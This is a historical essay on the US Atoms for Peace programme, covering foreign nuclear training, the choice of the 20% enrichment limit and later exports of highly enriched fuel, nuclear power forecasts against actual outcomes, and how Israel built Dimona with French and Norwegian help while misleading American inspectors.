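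The Commission followed its graduates' careers and in 1960 reported with satisfaction that many were leading nuclear programmes at home. In 1979 the auditors viewed similar information less favourably. Former Argonne students included the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, a director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, and the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, who also managed that country's uranium enrichment company. All three countries had nuclear weapons programmes at some point. But the list proves little, because a country with few nuclear specialists would naturally promote those it had sent to Argonne, whatever it later decided to build.

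Laboratory officials told GAO auditors that most visitors already knew the theory when they arrived, and that many held doctorates. Many also stayed in the United States, and the 36 foreign researchers the auditors interviewed typically planned to become American citizens, which would have made them a loss to any programme at home. GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much the training had contributed to the spread of weapons. That seems right for the totals, because British and West German scientists were two of the three largest groups in the largest category, and their numbers don't show how a country with little nuclear industry might start a bomb programme. India's 1,367 researchers are harder to dismiss, though the figure doesn't show what they studied.

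### What became public at Geneva

The United Nations held its first International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which the United States had proposed, in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. Some 1,428 delegates from 73 countries exchanged more than 1,000 papers, many containing information that the American and other governments had previously kept secret. One volume of the published proceedings covered reactor technology and chemical processing, including methods of separating plutonium from used fuel. The American delegation also brought a working pool reactor, which Switzerland bought under an agreement it had signed for the purpose in July.

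The release of nuclear information continued after the conference. In December 1956 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to release all information essential to the design, construction and operation of civilian power reactors. The Commission held a symposium on reprocessing in 1959, and in the early 1960s it lent a full-time consultant to Eurochemic, a company that twelve West European countries had set up to build a reprocessing plant in Belgium. Between 1954 and 1968 it also gave 87 libraries of unclassified nuclear documents, each with about 60,000 items, to 62 countries and five international organisations.

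The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission called the Geneva conference "the greatest concrete accomplishment of the Atoms-for-Peace program to date". It was also the hardest part of the program for the United States to undo, because the Commission could recall leased fuel or refuse to renew an agreement but could not take back papers that 73 delegations had carried home. By the late 1970s, according to GAO, nearly all the basic chemistry and practical technology of reprocessing was public, apart from details of military fuel. Enrichment technology stayed mostly secret, so the plutonium route was easier to study than the uranium one.

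American officials replied that other countries would develop the technology anyway, alone or with help from other suppliers, and that the United States would have more influence over their programmes by taking part in them. This argument was strongest for industrial countries. University teachers told the auditors that a student who had learned the principles of reprocessing still could not build a plant. In the Manhattan Project, too, engineering had been a bigger obstacle than physics. But a small country that wanted to separate plutonium after 1955 could start from published chemistry, which would have saved it some years of research and some failed experiments.

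### The choice of 20%

In 1954 the National Security Council told the Atomic Energy Commission to supply foreign research reactors with uranium that was not of "weapons quality". The Commission's reactor staff found no official definition of the phrase, so they proposed their own.

Physics does not provide an obvious place to set the enrichment limit. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) explains that a weapon needs more uranium as enrichment falls, and that the amount rises steeply but without a sudden step. The staff could have made the safest choice, a limit so low that no quantity of the material would explode, but this would have made the reactors considerably worse.

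They therefore worked out what a reactor would lose at each level of enrichment. American research reactors commonly used uranium enriched to 93%. The staff calculated that with 20% fuel, a reactor would need only 20 to 25% more uranium-235 and slightly higher power to produce the same supply of neutrons. The extra cost would be small. Below 20%, the amount of uranium-235 needed rose quickly, and at 10% a reactor might need two or three times as much as at 93%, so a limit near 20% was about as low as the designers could go cheaply.

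The Atomic Energy Commission paper recommended accepting uranium enriched to 10% or less in any amount. Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% would be acceptable only if the total in any one country stayed below a set limit, because the staff did not think they could rule out a weapon made from a large enough stock. They therefore knew that the 20% line was a compromise between safety and convenience.

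Enrichment of around 20% had another advantage, which the staff did not use in their argument. Later analysts found that the combined risk from fresh fuel and plutonium is lowest at about that level. Very low enrichment makes the fuel less useful for a bomb, but the reactor then produces more plutonium. The National Academies compare two 40-megawatt reactors. One runs on natural uranium, which is of little use to a bomb-maker, but makes about 8 kg of plutonium a year. The other makes less than 100 grams of plutonium a year but needs about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

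### Exports at 90%

The limit held for about three years. In 1957 the Commission was already making exceptions for gram quantities used in research and for reactors that test materials under intense radiation. In 1958 it changed the general policy and agreed to supply highly enriched fuel for ordinary research reactors, up to 8 kg of uranium-235 per core, if the customer's agreement contained full safeguards against military use. Denmark was to be the first recipient, for a reactor that would run on 90% enriched fuel. Keeley records that the two governments amended their agreement that June.

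The United States exported highly enriched fuel mainly because it performed better. Foreign scientists wanted the fuel that American laboratories used, which gave more neutrons at the same reactor power. Staff figures from 1954 put the gain at a modest level, perhaps a fifth to a quarter. The loss of security was greater, since a thief or a government could turn the new fuel into a weapon without enriching it further. One core held only about a third of a significant quantity, but reactors need spare and replacement fuel, and some sites accumulated much more than one core. The Soviet Union also exported highly enriched fuel, at up to 80% enrichment.

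As exports grew, the programme lost its safest feature, the use of fuel enriched to only 20%. That fuel was of almost no use to anyone trying to build a bomb from a small reactor's supply, whereas the 90% enriched fuel that replaced it could be taken from storage and used in a weapon.

### Getting the fuel back

In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert the reactors it had supplied so that they could run on uranium enriched to less than 20%. At the lower enrichment, a fuel plate needed nearly five times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235, a problem the staff had foreseen in 1954. Engineers therefore needed denser fuels. Suitable ones became available for many reactors in the late 1980s, but some high-performance reactors still had none.

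The programme kept growing, and its completion date kept moving back. By the mid-1980s it covered about 70 reactors, 42 of them abroad. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried more about terrorists and added reactors that other countries had designed. In 2005 they planned to convert or close 105 reactors by 2014, but in 2014 the list had 200 reactors and they expected to finish in 2035. The National Academies attribute part of the delay to the wider task.

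Conversion did not remove the fuel that reactors had already used. The earlier American policy of taking it back had lapsed, and in 1994 the government was preparing a new one. *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU* (Matos, 1994) counted 104 reactors in 41 countries with American-origin fuel of the main types. It projected that by January 1996 they would have about 14,300 used or partly used fuel elements, about 9,200 of them highly enriched.

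This fuel was still dangerous after use in a reactor, because the main type of spent highly enriched fuel still averaged about 61% uranium-235. The spent fuel of this type outside reactor cores contained about 1,200 kg of uranium-235, or 48 significant quantities by the IAEA's measure. Developing countries had only 76 kg of that, about three significant quantities, and most of the rest was in rich countries, chiefly American allies. The figures leave out fresh fuel, which is easier to steal and to use, but they suggest that by the 1990s American exports posed more danger in poorly guarded laboratories in friendly countries than in large stocks held by governments that wanted a bomb.

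The United States resumed taking back fuel in 1996 and paid for shipments from poorer countries, but the work remains unfinished. The National Academies put the world's civilian stock of highly enriched uranium at slightly more than 60 tonnes in 2015, about a twentieth of the military stock. That total, which includes material from Russia and other suppliers, shows how far the use of such fuel had spread beyond the small reactors of the 1950s.

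### The dispute over the line itself

The conversion programme made 20% enrichment an international standard. The IAEA classes uranium below that level as unusable in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment, and in 2016 the National Academies found a broad consensus that 20% was a sound target for research reactors. They also warned that a country with its own enrichment plant, even a small one, could quickly raise fuel from just under 20% to weapon grade.

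In June 2024 the physicists Scott Kemp, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel and two colleagues went further, arguing in *Science* that a large enough quantity of uranium enriched to just below 20% could be used in a weapon without further enrichment, and that governments should reconsider the limit. They were concerned about planned power reactors that would need tonnes of this fuel, whereas a research reactor holds a few kilograms.

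Defenders of the 20% enrichment ceiling have a good case when it comes to research reactors, because the amounts of uranium are small and replacing 90% fuel with 20% fuel makes a weapon much harder to build. That case depends on the amounts staying small, as the staff of 1954 recognized when they limited the quantity of all uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. The 20% ceiling became a world standard without the limit on quantity that was supposed to go with it.

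## Promises of cheap nuclear energy and how they fared

Governments accepted the American conditions on reactors and fuel largely because they expected large benefits, above all cheap electricity. The officials and scientists who promoted nuclear energy in the 1950s encouraged these expectations.

### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954, a few weeks after the new Atomic Energy Act became law, Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted longer lives and an end to great famines. Strauss said he was speaking for himself, not for the Atomic Energy Commission, because a serious government body should not make predictions.

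Defenders of the nuclear industry have since argued that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers a hydrogen bomb, not fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei in a reactor. Fusion research was secret in 1954, so he could not have named it. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejects this reading in the commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it, and the staff's suggestions for the speech were all about fission. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles" (reactors), he repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he disclosed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

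Electricity companies disliked the phrase "too cheap to meter" from the start, because fuel is a small part of a household's bill. In *Some Topical Atomic Power Questions* (1964), Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, put the American consumer price at about 26 mills (2.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour and the fuel cost of the cheapest planned nuclear station at 1.66 mills. At those prices, free fuel would have cut the bill by about 6%.

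Official forecasts were more cautious. TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported that the American delegation to that year's Geneva conference thought nuclear power might cost as little as 4 mills per kilowatt-hour by 1970. Ordinary American power cost 3 mills in 1955. Britain, where electricity was more expensive, planned to get 40% of its supply from reactors by 1975 but got about 10%.

### Fusion, Euratom and fresh water

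The boldest promise at Geneva came from Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme and presided over the conference. He predicted that within two decades scientists would find a way of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", as IAEA's *Celebrating fifty years of fusion* (2008) records, and that this would solve the world's energy problem forever. He told reporters that he was being conservative. By the second Geneva conference, in 1958, the British physicist John Cockcroft thought it might take ten years for a fusion experiment to produce as much energy as it used, and at least ten more to learn whether a power station would pay. Bhabha kept to his date, answering "Twenty minus two" when a reporter asked how long fusion would now take, according to Modern Power Systems, but no power station runs on fusion yet.

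Bhabha also told the delegates that underdeveloped regions could not fully industrialise without atomic energy, according to a biography excerpted in Governance Now's *Homi Bhabha* (2023). This claim probably mattered more for poor countries, because it presented reactors as necessary for development when they were only one way of generating electricity.

Western Europe was the most important market for American reactor builders. In 1958 Euratom asked for American help to install a million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1963. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958), which sent the National Security Council a progress report by the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, ranked the plan with the founding of the IAEA. Washington offered construction loans, fuel on deferred payment, guarantees against fuel failure and an assured buyer for the plutonium. A year later, in another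 memorandum from Lay, the two agencies reported that Europe had too much coal, prospectors had found new oil and Saharan gas, and enthusiasm was fading. Utilities eventually built three stations under the plan, in Italy, West Germany and France, with a combined capacity of about 650,000 kilowatts. The last started up in 1967.

American promoters then proposed using waste heat from very large reactors to distil seawater. Engineers at Oak Ridge designed "agro-industrial" complexes for desert coasts, in which reactors would power fertiliser and aluminium works and irrigate farms. In the late 1960s Eisenhower and Strauss, both out of office, proposed nuclear desalination plants that would give Israel and its Arab neighbours a reason to cooperate. Nobody built them. Plans for a full-scale demonstration plant on the coast near Los Angeles collapsed in 1968 when its estimated cost rose from $444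 million to $765 million. The economists Marion Clawson and Hans Landsberg and the chemist Lyle Alexander argued in *Science* in 1969 that desalted water would cost far more than it was worth to farmers. A Soviet reactor on the Caspian Sea supplied fresh water from 1973 to 1999, but to a city, which can pay more for water than a farm can.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Official forecasts of nuclear capacity can be tested more strictly than speeches. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, written in 1975 by IAEA staff members Goodman and Krymm, compiled the main forecasts, and Bodansky (2004) gives the capacity the United States actually reached. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, about the output of one large reactor.

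| Forecast | Subject | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962 | US capacity in 1980 | 40 GW | About 52 GW |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962 | Nuclear share of US electricity in 2000 | Up to two thirds | About one fifth |
| National plans collected by Eklund, 1964 | Capacity outside the Soviet bloc in 1980 | About 120 GW | About 120 GW |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | US capacity in 2000 | 850–1,400 GW | 98 GW |
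| IAEA, 1974 | World capacity in 2000 | 3,600 GW, at most 5,300 | About 350 GW |
| IAEA, 1974 | Capacity in developing countries in 2000, without China | 360 GW | Under 30 GW |

The forecasts for 1980 made in the early 1960s were good, and the American one was too low. The huge errors came later, after a boom in reactor orders and the oil shock of 1973, partly because forecasters assumed that electricity demand would keep growing by 7 or 8% a year, as it had since the war. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear plants to make up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The real total was roughly 3,500 GW, a tenth of it nuclear. Their forecast was therefore about two and a half times too high for total capacity and about four times too high for the nuclear share.

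Forecasters were slow to stop overestimating nuclear capacity. In 1980 the IAEA still forecast 1,030 to 1,650 GW for 2000. By the end of the century, forecasters were underestimating it. The International Energy Agency, a separate body that advises rich oil-importing countries, projected 323 GW for 2020, according to World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, but actual capacity that year was about 390 GW.

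Nuclear power's share of world electricity rose from under 1% in 1960 to 16% in 1986, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007), and stayed at about that level for two decades. It had fallen to about 11% by 2013, according to Engineering News' *Growth, but no renaissance* (2014), and was about 9% in 2024. Reactors were by then producing about as much electricity as they ever had, but other sources had grown faster.

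### Why costs did not fall

The price of nuclear electricity depends mainly on the cost of building the station and the interest paid during construction, because running the station costs relatively little. Eklund gave this as one reason for nuclear power's slow start. Interest rates were high, coal-fired stations were becoming cheaper to build because their units were larger, and coal and oil had become cheaper although planners had expected their prices to rise. He also admitted that the engineering had proved harder than expected.

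Eklund thought the turning point had come in December 1963, when a New Jersey utility ordered a 515-megawatt station at Oyster Creek from General Electric at a fixed price, with no direct government subsidy. It would cost $132 per kilowatt and produce electricity at 4.25 mills per kilowatt-hour, as cheaply as coal. Competitors said the contractor would lose money at that price, and manufacturers did lose heavily on this and similar contracts. But the price had persuaded customers. In the first nine months of 1966, according to Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*, American utilities announced more than 17,000 megawatts of new nuclear plant, three times the total for all of 1965. They were soon ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the largest in operation produced 255, so nobody could check the estimates against experience.

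Construction costs then rose steeply. Capital charges were expected to make up 2.03 of the 4.25 mills that each kilowatt-hour from Oyster Creek would cost. Had the station cost three times as much to build, at the same interest rate, its electricity would have cost about 8.3 mills, and many later American stations cost more than three times their budgets. In *Joule* in 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as engineering services and the supervision of labour. They also found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first. Changing safety rules, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, forced builders to redo finished work while interest accumulated.

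Researchers disagree about whether rising construction costs were inevitable. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that costs per kilowatt rose even in France, which had one state utility and a few standard designs. Official French accounts published in 2012 showed a gentler rise. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared seven countries in 2016 and found much milder increases outside the United States, and falling costs in South Korea. Their critics, including Grubler, replied that the comparison left out interest during construction, which makes up a large part of the cost of delays, and that outsiders could not check the Korean figures. The researchers agree that the American experience was unusually bad. Their findings give little support to the 1950s expectation that costs would fall steadily wherever people built reactors.

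### Small grids and scarce capital

Many developing countries also had grids too small for a large reactor. Engineers usually keep any single generating unit below about a tenth of a grid's capacity, because a larger one could black out the country if it failed. A 600-megawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of about 6,000 megawatts, which few poor countries had in the 1960s or 1970s. Manufacturers kept making reactors bigger to reduce the cost per kilowatt, which made them even less suitable for small grids. Eklund noted that electricity cost consumers 120 mills in Togo, more than four times the American price. Togo would have gained most from cheap power, but its total demand was a fraction of one reactor's output.

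Small reactors were available but expensive. General Electric was also building two 190-megawatt units at Tarapur in India, at $267 per kilowatt, twice the figure for Oyster Creek. The company blamed the smaller size, the isolated site and unusual construction difficulties. Buyers also had to find most of the money in foreign currency. Goodman and Krymm wrote that this forced many developing countries to put off projects that would otherwise have been highly profitable. The World Bank made one nuclear loan, to Italy in 1959, and then financed no nuclear projects for over sixty years. World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* reports that the Bank and other development banks are now considering support for extending the lives of existing plants and for new modular reactors.

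### What the programme did deliver

France and South Korea show what nuclear power could offer a country with the grid and the money for it. France built most of its reactors from an American design, at first under licence, and gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. South Korea received an American grant for a research reactor, bought its first power station from Westinghouse, and learned to build its own. It now gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors and has exported four to the United Arab Emirates. Both countries had a strong state utility that could borrow cheaply and order the same design repeatedly.

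Radioactive isotopes reached far more countries than nuclear power did. In 1958 American officials estimated that US industry was already saving over $500 million a year by using them, mostly to measure thickness and control flow. Cobalt-60 machines made radiotherapy possible in hospitals that could not maintain more complicated equipment. Doctors now use technetium-99m, whose parent isotope comes mainly from research reactors, in tens of millions of scans a year. Plant breeders have used radiation to produce mutations, and the international register lists more than 3,000 crop varieties bred with radiation or chemicals, though it doesn't show how much they added to harvests. Insects sterilised by radiation helped rid North America of the screwworm, a parasite of cattle.

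These benefits were real, but they required much less sharing of nuclear technology than the programme involved. The United States had been exporting isotopes since 1947, and hospitals could use them without having their own reactors.

### Whom the promise served

The historian Jacob Hamblin argues in *The Wretched Atom* (2021) that the promise of abundance mainly served those who made it. In his account, the promise made the United States look humane while it built more bombs, and helped it secure uranium and other ores from poorer countries. He adds that American officials steered those countries towards using isotopes and radiation in farming, although many of their governments wanted power stations.

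The officials' papers support part of this. One of their stated aims in 1958 was to strengthen American leadership "in the eyes of the world". They also hoped that building "middle generation" reactors abroad would bring the United States closer to cheap nuclear power at the lowest cost to the government. European customers would in effect pay for part of America's development work.

But recipient countries also promoted nuclear power and sought it out. Bhabha promised more than Strauss did, and in 1959 India and Spain were pressing Washington for subsidies like those it had offered Euratom. The promoters also risked their own money on the forecasts. American utilities ordered and later cancelled more than a hundred reactors, which is hard to explain if the industry knew that the promises were empty. Hamblin's argument is most convincing for the 1950s and the poorest countries, where officials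 offered nuclear solutions before asking what the problem was. The false forecasts of the 1970s look more like mistakes that were widely shared.

### The effect on the bargain

The NPT made the promise part of a bargain by offering countries that renounced nuclear weapons the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. For most of them, this meant fellowships, isotopes and perhaps a small reactor. The threat of losing fuel supplies can restrain a country with nuclear power stations, but it means little to one with a 1-megawatt research reactor. The shortfall therefore weakened the suppliers' leverage and gave developing countries a grievance when suppliers later tightened their controls.

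The 360 GW of reactors forecast for developing countries would have produced about 80 tonnes of plutonium a year, or roughly 10,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The reactors those countries actually had in 2000 produced less than a tenth of that. Although nobody had planned it, high construction costs probably did more than any safeguard to limit the stockpiles that Robert Bowie had warned of in 1953.

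But the forecasts, while people believed them, strengthened the civilian case for reprocessing, which rested on breeder reactors. Goodman and Krymm calculated that reactors would almost exhaust the world's assured reserves of cheap uranium by 1990, and they expected 856 GW of breeders outside the communist countries by 2000. The actual figure was below 1 GW, but in 1975 a government that wanted a reprocessing plant could cite a forecast by IAEA staff.

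## Israel's American and French reactors, 1955–1969

Israel signed an agreement for nuclear cooperation with the United States on 12 July 1955, the second country to do so, and secretly assembled its first nuclear devices in the spring of 1967. Between those dates, the United States supplied it with a reactor at Nahal Soreq, south of Tel Aviv, and France supplied one near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Most of the evidence on how the US government viewed the reactors comes from documents that the historian Avner Cohen and William Burr have published through the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that gets American government records declassified.

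The plutonium figures in the table are rough. They scale down the output of larger reactors of the same types.

| | Nahal Soreq | Dimona |
|---|---|---|
| Main supplier | United States | France |
| Agreement | July 1955, public | October 1957, secret |
| Start-up | June 1960 | December 1963 |
| Heat output | 5 megawatts | 26 megawatts, as declared |
| Type and fuel | Light water, 90% enriched uranium | Heavy water, natural uranium |
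| Plutonium per year | Around 10 grams | 5–7 kg |
| Reprocessing plant | None | Underground, finished about 1965 |

### What the Americans supplied and refused

Israel's nuclear officials first wanted a more useful reactor from Washington than the one at Soreq. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr 2015) recounts that in July 1956 Ernst David Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, asked Lewis Strauss for help with a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor and for 10 tonnes of heavy water. Such a reactor would have made 8 kg of plutonium in three or four years. The Americans replied in September that they could help only under a new agreement with stricter safeguards, because of the reactor's "plutonium production capabilities". Israel dropped the request.

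A year later Israel went back to the standard offer, a small pool reactor built by the American company AMF Atomics. Even with the 20% enriched fuel allowed by the 1955 agreement, a 5-megawatt pool reactor would have needed more than 40 years to make 8 kg of plutonium. Before the reactor started up, the two governments changed the agreement to allow 90% enriched uranium, according to JTA's *U.S. to Give Israel Enriched Uranium for Atom Reactor; Pact Signed*. That fuel contains so little uranium-238 that making the same amount of plutonium would have taken several centuries. Israel would also have had to withhold used fuel it had promised to return, and separate the plutonium in a plant that the Americans had not supplied.

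The 90% enriched uranium was a more serious risk than the plutonium, but one core held only about a third of a significant quantity. To use it, Israel would have had to empty the reactor and break the agreement, which American observers would almost certainly have noticed.

### The French package

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, ordered a secret study of how Israel could build a nuclear programme capable of producing explosives. He gave the task to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the Ministry of Defence. Bergmann advocated self-reliance, but Peres thought Israel should buy as complete a package as possible from a foreign supplier.

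By early 1956 he had settled on France. That September, the month the Americans answered Bergmann, the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor without a reprocessing plant. The American conditions therefore can't have caused Israel's turn to France, though they left it with less reason to look elsewhere. French leaders approved the sale in October at Sèvres, near Paris, where France, Britain and Israel were secretly planning their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal.

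During the Suez war, the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against Britain, France and Israel. France had decided in 1954 to become a nuclear power. The threats made it more determined to do so, and it agreed to help Israel do the same. France would now sell Israel a reactor comparable to G-1, a French reactor at Marcoule for making plutonium, instead of the small one first planned. Peres signed the final agreements in October 1957.

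The package also included an underground reprocessing plant six storeys deep. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) draws on the French journalist Pierre Péan, who found that the agreement between the governments tacitly allowed the plant and that the French company Saint-Gobain supplied it directly. In 1986 Francis Perrin, who had run the French atomic energy commission in the 1950s and 1960s, acknowledged that Dimona had been a complete weapons complex from the start.

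France attached conditions to the reactor deal. In December 1960 its foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the Americans that France would supply the uranium and receive any plutonium the reactor made. French officials added that the two countries had agreed on exclusively peaceful use and that French inspectors would visit. But Israel would have had little use for its large plutonium extraction plant if it had to send the plutonium to France, and it never returned any used fuel.

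The decisive help came from France, which supplied both the reactor and the means of reprocessing its fuel. This help was unconnected to Atoms for Peace. France was arming a partner it had just fought a war alongside, which is broadly consistent with political scientist Matthew Kroenig's theory that states give such help for strategic reasons.

### Heavy water under a promise

Dimona also needed heavy water, and outside the United States only the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro had any to sell. Bergmann wanted 20 tonnes, cheaply and if possible without safeguards. His friend Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's atomic energy institute, was willing to be flexible about controls. In August 1957 Randers wrote to the director of Noratom, a new company promoting the Norwegian nuclear industry, that Israel needed the water for a 40-megawatt "production reactor". At that power Dimona could have made 8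 to 10 kg of plutonium a year.

The Norwegian Foreign Ministry insisted on safeguards, and in February 1959 Israel promised to use the heavy water peacefully and to allow inspections. Noratom then bought back heavy water it had sold to Britain, which no longer needed it, and had it shipped to Israel directly from a British port, so the company did not have to apply for a Norwegian export licence. When Israel later asked for five more tonnes, British officials had heard about Dimona and refused, as JTA's *Reports of 1950s Israeli nuke deal prove tricky for British government* records.

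The promise covered any plutonium made with the Norwegian heavy water, so using that plutonium in a bomb would break it. Norway made little effort to check whether Israel kept the promise. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*, it inspected only once, in 1961, when a former defence minister, Jens Christian Hauge, was in Israel on a private visit. The reactor did not start for another two years, so there was no plutonium to check.

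The United States also sold Israel heavy water. The Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters* puts the amount at 3.9 tonnes between 1959 and 1963, also under a pledge of peaceful use, and counts it towards Dimona's supply. If it did go into the reactor, it was the most direct material contribution the United States made to the Israeli bomb. Israel probably could have done without it, since the Norwegian shipments alone came to the 20 tonnes that Bergmann had set out to get.

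### What the American programme gave besides

American training reached Dimona, though the surviving records show little of it. In 1964 the head of mechanical engineering there, a Mr Rutenberg, told a U.S. inspection team that he had attended the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology from late 1959 to late 1960. By then France had already designed the reactor and construction was under way. The team's *Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964) also mentions a reactor theorist who had worked in France for two years and five operators who had trained in Switzerland. Israelis gained practice in running a reactor at Soreq. All this was useful, but France was already providing training and technical help with the Dimona reactor itself.

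A declassified Pentagon study, cited in NTI's *Soreq Nuclear Research Center*, reports that Israel designs and makes nuclear weapons at the Soreq centre. If so, the weapons work takes place next to the American reactor but doesn't depend on it. The 1955 agreement gave American observers no access to the weapons work.

Soreq was probably more valuable to Israel as cover for Dimona than as a source of neutrons. Cohen and Burr think that by 1958 Israel planned to use the American package to camouflage Dimona. The cover worked in April 1958, when Bergmann told an American diplomat that Israel intended to build an "experimental nuclear reactor" within two or two and a half years. American intelligence assumed that he meant Soreq and did not pursue the matter. After the discovery of Dimona, Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, complained that Israel was trying to make people confuse the two reactors.

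Atoms for Peace also made it easier for Israel to present Dimona as a civilian project. By 1960, the American government had been telling small countries for five years that a research reactor was the natural first step towards nuclear electricity. Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament on 21 December 1960 that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science, and Israeli officials called it an interim step towards power stations. Americans who had heard their own government make similar claims found this explanation plausible for years.

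### How Washington found out

Contacts made through the programme also helped to expose the secret. In late July 1960 an employee of AMF, the company that had built Soreq, told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that French workers were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard it from an Israeli oil executive. That autumn Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, went to Israel to advise on nuclear education. He noticed that the country was training far more people than its declared projects needed, and someone let slip that one institute expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg reported to officials in Washington on 1 December.

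Israeli and French officials, meanwhile, gave misleading answers about the site. When the American ambassador asked about it during a helicopter flight in September, his host, Addy Cohen of the Israeli Treasury, said it was a textile plant. A French atomic energy official said his commission was not helping Israel to build a power reactor, which was literally true because Dimona was not designed to generate electricity.

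On 8 December an intelligence estimate concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the complex. Washington could have known earlier, because Norway had told an American official about the heavy-water sale in June 1959, but the record never got beyond the middle levels of the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The official inquiry blamed lost reports and poor follow-up. Dino Brugioni, who had worked at the CIA's photographic centre, later said that Eisenhower and Strauss had seen aerial photographs of a probable nuclear site in 1958 and had not reacted. Cohen and Burr leave the matter open. They think that discovering the project a year or two earlier might have ended it, because Washington could have pressed France and Norway to withdraw while the project was still fragile.

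Eisenhower's advisers also suspected that American aid and tax-deductible donations had paid for Dimona. Couve de Murville said he had assumed so. Nobody established the amount, and estimates of the total cost ran from about $40 million to $200 million. With only weeks left in office, the administration asked questions, urged Israel to accept IAEA inspection and avoided a public quarrel.

### What the American visitors could see

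Ben-Gurion refused IAEA inspection but would accept visitors from friendly countries. American scientists visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969, according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr 2025). In 1963 President Kennedy, who cared more about the matter than his predecessor or his successors, forced Israel to accept regular visits.

The Israeli hosts openly discussed reprocessing with the visitors. *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* (Staebler and Croach, 1961), the report of the first two visitors, records that in May 1961 the hosts planned a pilot plant for 1 kg of used fuel a day, far too little for the reactor's whole output. In January 1964 they told the next team they had postponed it indefinitely, and showed them the empty cell, stacked with crates. The real plant was being built underground. Four months before the 1964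 visit, Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion, had told senior ministers he feared the Americans would find it.

The 1964 team spent 11 hours at the site, on a Saturday when few people were working, and examined some buildings by torchlight. It noticed that Israel was preparing to produce 50 to 60 tonnes of uranium metal a year, five or six times what the reactor needed on its declared schedule. The team also warned that three visitors without police powers could not be expected to detect skilfully concealed facilities, even in two full days.

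Later that year the State Department asked for two days on site, access to operating records and independent measurements, which might have revealed how hard Israel was running the reactor and where the used fuel went. Eshkol refused, insisting that the Americans were guests, not inspectors, and President Johnson did not press him. The next team had ten hours and found "no near term possibility of a weapons development program". Israel finished the underground plant that year and began making weapons plutonium in 1966.

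In its 1966 report, published by the National Security Archive, the American team that visited Dimona acknowledged that Israel might have deliberately deceived it. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that Dimona had a reprocessing plant, finished or nearly so, and that Israel was six to eight weeks from a bomb. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) shows that American intelligence had reported such a plant as early as December 1960. Later estimates, however, treated the question as unsettled. Another team visited Dimona in April 1967 and stated that no reprocessing plant existed or was being built there. About a month later, as war with Egypt approached, Israel assembled two or three devices with plutonium cores from Dimona.

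The inspectors could confirm that the reactor existed and estimate its size, but otherwise they saw only what its owners chose to show them. Their visits also did some harm, because each reassuring report gave Washington a reason to put off a confrontation. Cohen and Burr believe that the stricter rules of 1964 would have given the inspectors a realistic chance of success. That is plausible, but a government willing to hide a six-storey factory underground might well have ended the visits rather than accept those rules.

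### The understanding of 1969

By late 1968 American officials thought that Israel either had the bomb or soon would. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, was negotiating the sale of Phantom jets to Israel and tried to use the sale to get Israel to sign the NPT. Israel had promised since 1965 not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Warnke took this to rule out possessing the parts of a weapon. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, thought that a country introduced a weapon only by testing it or announcing it. The two sides signed the sale agreement, each keeping its own definition.

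Burr and Cohen (2014) trace the argument inside the new Nixon administration. The Pentagon wanted to hold back the Phantom jets until Israel gave assurances. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote in July 1969 that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had told American diplomats in 1965 that he believed Israel was building nuclear weapons. He now wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon declined to use the jets as leverage.

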